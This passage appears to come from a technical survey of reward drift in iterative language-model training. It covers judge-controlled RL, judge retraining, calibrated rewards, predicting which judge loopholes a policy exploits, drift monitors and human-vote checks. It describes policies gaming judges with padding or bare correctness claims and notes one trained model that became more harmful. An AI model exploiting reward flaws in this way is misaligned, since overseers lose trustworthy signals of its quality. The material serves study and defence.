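A single score can rise because one quality improves while the others get worse. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that keeps the qualities separate for longer, using a preference model that compares answers along three learned dimensions. For each dimension, the method calculates how strongly an answer beats the others in its group. Before adding the results, it rescales them so that all three dimensions have the same spread and none dominates just because its numbers are larger.

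A controller watches for imbalance. Let $\alpha_l^{(t)}$ be dimension $l$'s share of the total variance in the scores at step $t$, before rescaling. The controller measures how far these shares have moved from their starting values:

$$\mathcal{D}(t) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(t)} \log\frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}.$$

When $\mathcal{D}$ exceeds 0.2, the controller multiplies each dimension's weight by $\sqrt{\alpha_l^{(0)}/\alpha_l^{(t)}}$, rescales the weights to average 1, and raises the KL penalty by 50%, up to a cap. For example, if three dimensions start with equal shares and shift to 70%, 20% and 10%, $\mathcal{D}$ is about 0.30. The weights then change from 1 each to 0.54, 1.02 and 1.44, roughly halving the weight of the dominant dimension.

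The main results come from three training epochs, each a pass through the prompts with fresh answers. A longer test trained Llama-3-8B for five epochs, with and without the controller. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are based on GPT-4 Turbo's judgments.

| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Off | 45.4 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 43.9 | 39.3 |
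| 2 billion parameters | On | 45.6 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | Off | 49.7 | 55.9 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 47.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | On | 49.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

By epoch five, the controlled runs scored 10.9 points higher than the uncontrolled ones with the smaller preference model and 8.7 points higher with the larger one. The benefit at epoch three is harder to explain. Without the controller, $\mathcal{D}$ ended that epoch at 0.18 and 0.11, below the level that triggers a correction, yet the controlled runs were already about four points ahead. Raising the trigger to 0.4 should have left the controller inactive most of the time, but that run still beat the uncontrolled one by 2.8 points. Drift may have crossed the trigger briefly during training, or scores may vary by several points from run to run. Such variation could also explain why the uncontrolled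 run was two points ahead at epoch two with the larger preference model.

Separating the dimensions seems to matter at least as much as the controller. After three epochs with the larger preference model, the win rate was 44.2% with one dimension and 56.5% with three. When the researchers rescaled all three together, the win rate was 52.3% and the answers were about 30% longer.

The controller measures imbalance rather than loss of quality. If a flaw raises all three scores equally, $\mathcal{D}$ stays near zero. Useful learning can also favour one dimension for a while, which may be why a very sensitive trigger of 0.05 did slightly worse than no controller. The preference model must also have learned to separate the qualities, which the round-one verdicts in the substance-and-polish example could not have taught it.

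### Retraining the judge without its own verdicts

Dynalize and the controller both leave the judge unchanged. A policy can eventually become too capable for a fixed judge to assess the differences between its answers. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) retrains the judge in every round on pairs of answers, and chooses the winner of each pair by how the answers were produced.

Each round has three stages. A Challenger learns to write tasks on which the judge gives low scores to another model, the Solver. The Solver then trains on the tasks where its own scores vary most. Finally, the judge trains on equal numbers of two kinds of pair:

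- The Solver's answer beats the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer tasks.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks beats the Solver's direct answer, because the subtasks should be easier to get right.

These rules are plausible but not always correct. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers without telling it which should win. In round one, it preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's 87.9% of the time, but the assembled answer to the direct one only 21.1% of the time. Judged by Opus's preferences, only about 55% of the judge's first training labels were right. The assembled answers won more than half of their comparisons from round four onward and later won 70% to 80%, while the Solver's win rate against the Challenger fell to about 66%.

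The table gives benchmark averages for Qwen3-4B-Base. R-Zero and G-Zero are earlier methods that also have a model write its own training tasks.

| Method | When progress stopped | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | Peak at round 2 | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| G-Zero | Peak at round 2 | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | Levelled off after round 3 | 52.7 | 16.4 |
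| J-Zero | Still improving at round 10 | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The most useful comparison is with the frozen judge, because the rest of the method is the same. Retraining the judge added 4.4 points on open-ended tasks. However, the run with the frozen judge levelled off without declining, so the experiment is better evidence that retraining raises the ceiling on performance than that it prevents reward drift.

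R-Zero and G-Zero differ from J-Zero in more than the judge. R-Zero rewards agreement with the majority of the model's own answers, which suits mathematics better than essays. G-Zero's Challenger writes hints, the method uses them to form pairs of Solver answers, and the Solver trains on those pairs with DPO. No model judges the answers, so the Solver can't learn to exploit a judge's preferences. But the quality of the pairs depends on the rule that turns hints into preferences, and SPIN's decline showed how a fixed rule can reward the worse answer.

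The early peaks also call for some caution. Chu and colleagues stopped training a method when its benchmark average began to fall and plotted each curve only up to its best checkpoint, so the curves don't show how far R-Zero and G-Zero would have declined or whether they would have recovered. Using the benchmarks to decide when to stop also makes the final scores less independent.

A separate test, RM-Bench, gives better evidence that the judge improved. On its hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, the judge's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% over the ten rounds, so it became less likely to mistake polish for quality. Its accuracy on easy pairs, where the better answer is also the more elaborate one, fell by 0.7 points.

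J-Zero uses no outside data during its rounds, but its judge is a Skywork reward model that, according to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs. The benefit also varied with the policy. With Llama-3.2-3B, the open-ended average rose only from 17.0 to 17.3. Language models judged all the open-ended benchmarks, so it is unclear whether people would see the same improvement through round ten.

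### Tracking the gap between reward and truth

A judge's scores are easier to monitor if they have a definite meaning. If a judge gives an answer a 0.8 chance of being correct, about 80% of such answers should be correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, where the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's accuracy, the judge chooses between "correct" and "incorrect" and returns a probability without writing any text. The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders, average the two probabilities to get $p$, and adjust the result:

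$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad a = 1.04,\quad b = -0.56.$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ to 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then kept both fixed. The adjustment lowers a probability of 0.90 to about 0.85 and one of 0.50 to about 0.36.

For comparison, they trained the same small policy with an ordinary judge that used the same 27-billion-parameter model, prompt and adjustment procedure. During training, the new judge's probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary judge. The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the new judge, 75.5% with the ordinary one, 76.9% with the answer key and 72.8% with random rewards. Each reward was used in only one run, so the 1.3-point difference between the two judges could be due to chance.

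Better probabilities make drift easier to see but may not prevent it. Because $a$ is positive, the adjustment never changes which of two answers scores higher. A judge that scores a polished wrong answer above a plain right one will still do so after the adjustment.

A large gap does not prove drift either. When the researchers trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28 and true accuracy was 0.17. The judge was overconfident on hard problems, but the share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout the run. Drift would have shown up as a change over time on comparable prompts.

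The average gap can also hide a failing judge. Suppose half the policy's answers are right, and the judge accepts 20% of the wrong ones and rejects 20% of the right ones. The gap is zero, and it stays zero if both error rates rise to 40%, although the reward is then far less useful. A team should therefore track the two error rates separately.

All of this requires labels kept from the judge, as in the hidden-answer audits described earlier. For essays, people would have to label a sample each round. With 200 labels, the margin of error on a share near 50% is about seven percentage points, so a gap of five points would be hard to detect.

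### Predicting which flaws a policy will find

It would be cheaper to identify the judge's dangerous flaws before training. A list of flaws is not enough, because a policy can learn only from answers that it actually produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a number they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}.$$

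A flaw's exposure, $N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$, is the expected number of times per step that training will reward it. Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the fraction of the starting policy's answers that have the flaw, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on those answers. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of answers and gets past the judge half the time has an exposure of 5.1. A flaw that gets past the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 1% of answers has an exposure of 2.3, so the first flaw should spread sooner even though the judge catches it more often.

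Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with judges that compared each answer with a reference. They studied 14 kinds of answer, such as stray symbols and bare claims of correctness, that contain no real mathematical work. The policy almost never produced these on its own, so the researchers planted them at different rates in its earlier fine-tuning data. A policy without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 training steps.

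The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table shows how often each measure picked the flaw that spread first.

| Measure taken before training | Correct predictions out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 |
| Judge's false-positive rate alone | 6 |
| Policy's rate of production alone | 2 |

The researchers recorded their predictions before training in ten further runs. Those based on exposure were correct in all six runs with only two planted flaws and in three of the four runs where a rule blocked one flaw. In the main runs, no flaw with an exposure below 1.92 spread. That threshold, taken from runs with four of the judges, also correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with three other judges.

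A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The policy exploited a less accurate judge (93.3%) in only one of three runs.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Under GRPO, an accepted answer receives a larger advantage when the judge rejects more of the other answers in its group. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, each accepted answer receives an advantage of $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$, which is about 1.9 when $q$ is 20% and 0.7 when it is 64%. A judge that is safe on easy problems may therefore still be vulnerable on hard ones.

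Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two planted flaws, the other flaw later took over because the judge accepted it more often. Because the researchers chose the flaws, the results don't show how well the method would find unknown ones. Zhang's audit of weak programming tests partly addresses this problem, since it starts with errors the untrained model already makes.

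For open-ended tasks, a team could estimate how often the policy pads, flatters or invents details, and how much more the judge rewards each habit than trusted readers do. Multiplying the two estimates for each habit would give a similar ranking of risks. Nobody has tested whether that ranking predicts which habit spreads first.

### Does a change in the answers reveal drift?

A monitor can measure how much the answers change instead of looking for particular flaws. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) combines changes in meaning (weighted 0.38), the statistical distribution of the text (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12) into a Goal Drift Index. The researchers fitted these weights to human labels of drift. SAHOO stops if the index exceeds 0.44 or an answer breaks all its constraints, among other conditions.

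In the test, an 8-billion-parameter model revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. Its quality score rose from 0.67 to 0.80 on programming, from 0.69 to 0.81 on mathematics and from 0.68 to 0.70 on truthfulness. The average index stayed below the threshold in all three areas.

SAHOO's results compare the first and last answers produced under its safeguards. Without a comparison to unguarded revision of the same tasks, they can't show how much harm the safeguards prevented. The revision process might have stayed within the threshold without the safeguards.

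The index also does little to distinguish good changes from bad ones, since correcting an error changes an answer's meaning just as introducing one does. All 170 constraint violations occurred on the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications, yet the average index was only slightly higher on those tasks (0.35) than on programming (0.32). A low index is therefore weak evidence that quality has held up, though a sudden jump could still be a useful reason for people to read some answers.

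### What can a few hundred human votes show?

People can judge quality directly, but the time they have limits how small a change they can detect. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected about 200 rated comparisons per model. Ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same base model, and visitors to a website compared the models' answers blind. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. New visitors rated the revised models. Both stages used NVIDIA's own chat model as a common reference.

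After statistical adjustment for length and formatting, eight of the ten models moved closer to the reference, and the median gain across all ten was 28 rating points. That gain would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent only from 50% to 54%. By a standard calculation, detecting this difference in a direct comparison takes about 1,200 votes. Much larger changes can be detected with a few hundred votes. For example, the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 207 points below the reference to 35 below, which raises its expected share of wins against the reference from 23% to 45%.

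The count of eight out of ten is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all ten gains depend on the reference model's rating, and an error in that rating would shift them all in the same direction. The agents had extra training time as well as the votes, so the results don't isolate the value of human feedback.

Human votes can have the same biases as a judge. In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the comparisons that had a winner. The median answer from the DeepSeek-trained model grew from 61 to 508 tokens between stages. The ratings adjust for length, but no adjustment can fully separate useful detail from padding.

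Votes can also fail to reveal serious problems. After the second stage, the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave far more harmful help on a safety benchmark, where its score rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Across the ten models, changes in human ratings were essentially unrelated to changes in benchmark performance, so a team that relied on either alone would have missed much of what changed.

### A practical check for each round

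A useful check combines fresh human comparisons with a saved earlier policy and a measure that has no role in training. Before the first round, the team saves the starting policy and chooses the measure. It could be a factual audit, a safety test or a set of expert ratings, provided that nobody uses it to train the judge, tune settings or pick checkpoints. After each round, the team then takes these steps:

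1. Sample one answer from the new policy and one from the saved policy for each of about 200 new prompts.
2. Ask people which answer is better, in random order and without showing which policy wrote it.
3. Ask the training judge to compare the same pairs.
4. Run the unused measure on both policies.
5. Count repeated openings, favourite words and answer lengths, which would have exposed the "Okay" and "galactic" habits at almost no cost.

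The most informative number is the gap between how often the judge prefers the new policy and how often people do. If the judge prefers it in 70% of pairs and people in 48%, the 22-point gap is far too large to be sampling error.

| Judge prefers | People prefer | Unused measure | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | New policy | Steady or better | Continue, and save the new policy as well |
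| New policy | Saved policy | Any result | Treat as reward drift and stop training on this judge |
| New policy | New policy | Worse | Look for forgetting, or for harm that readers can't see |
| Saved policy | Saved policy | Worse | Look first for unstable training or overtraining |

The team should keep comparing new policies with the original, even after it saves better ones, because small losses add up. Suppose people prefer each new policy to the previous one only 48% of the time. A test with 200 comparisons will usually miss this decline. After five rounds, however, under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the latest policy to the original only 40% of the time, which 200 comparisons can usually detect.

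Repeated testing will sometimes raise a false alarm. If each round's test has a 5% chance of signalling a decline that isn't there, ten rounds have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A second batch of comparisons can confirm a decline before the team discards a round's work.

When the decline is real, the team can return to the saved policy and add the human verdicts to the judge's pooled training data. The prompts behind those verdicts can no longer serve as an independent test, so the next round needs new ones. Readers also need enough time and expertise to notice convincing errors, as Wen and colleagues showed.
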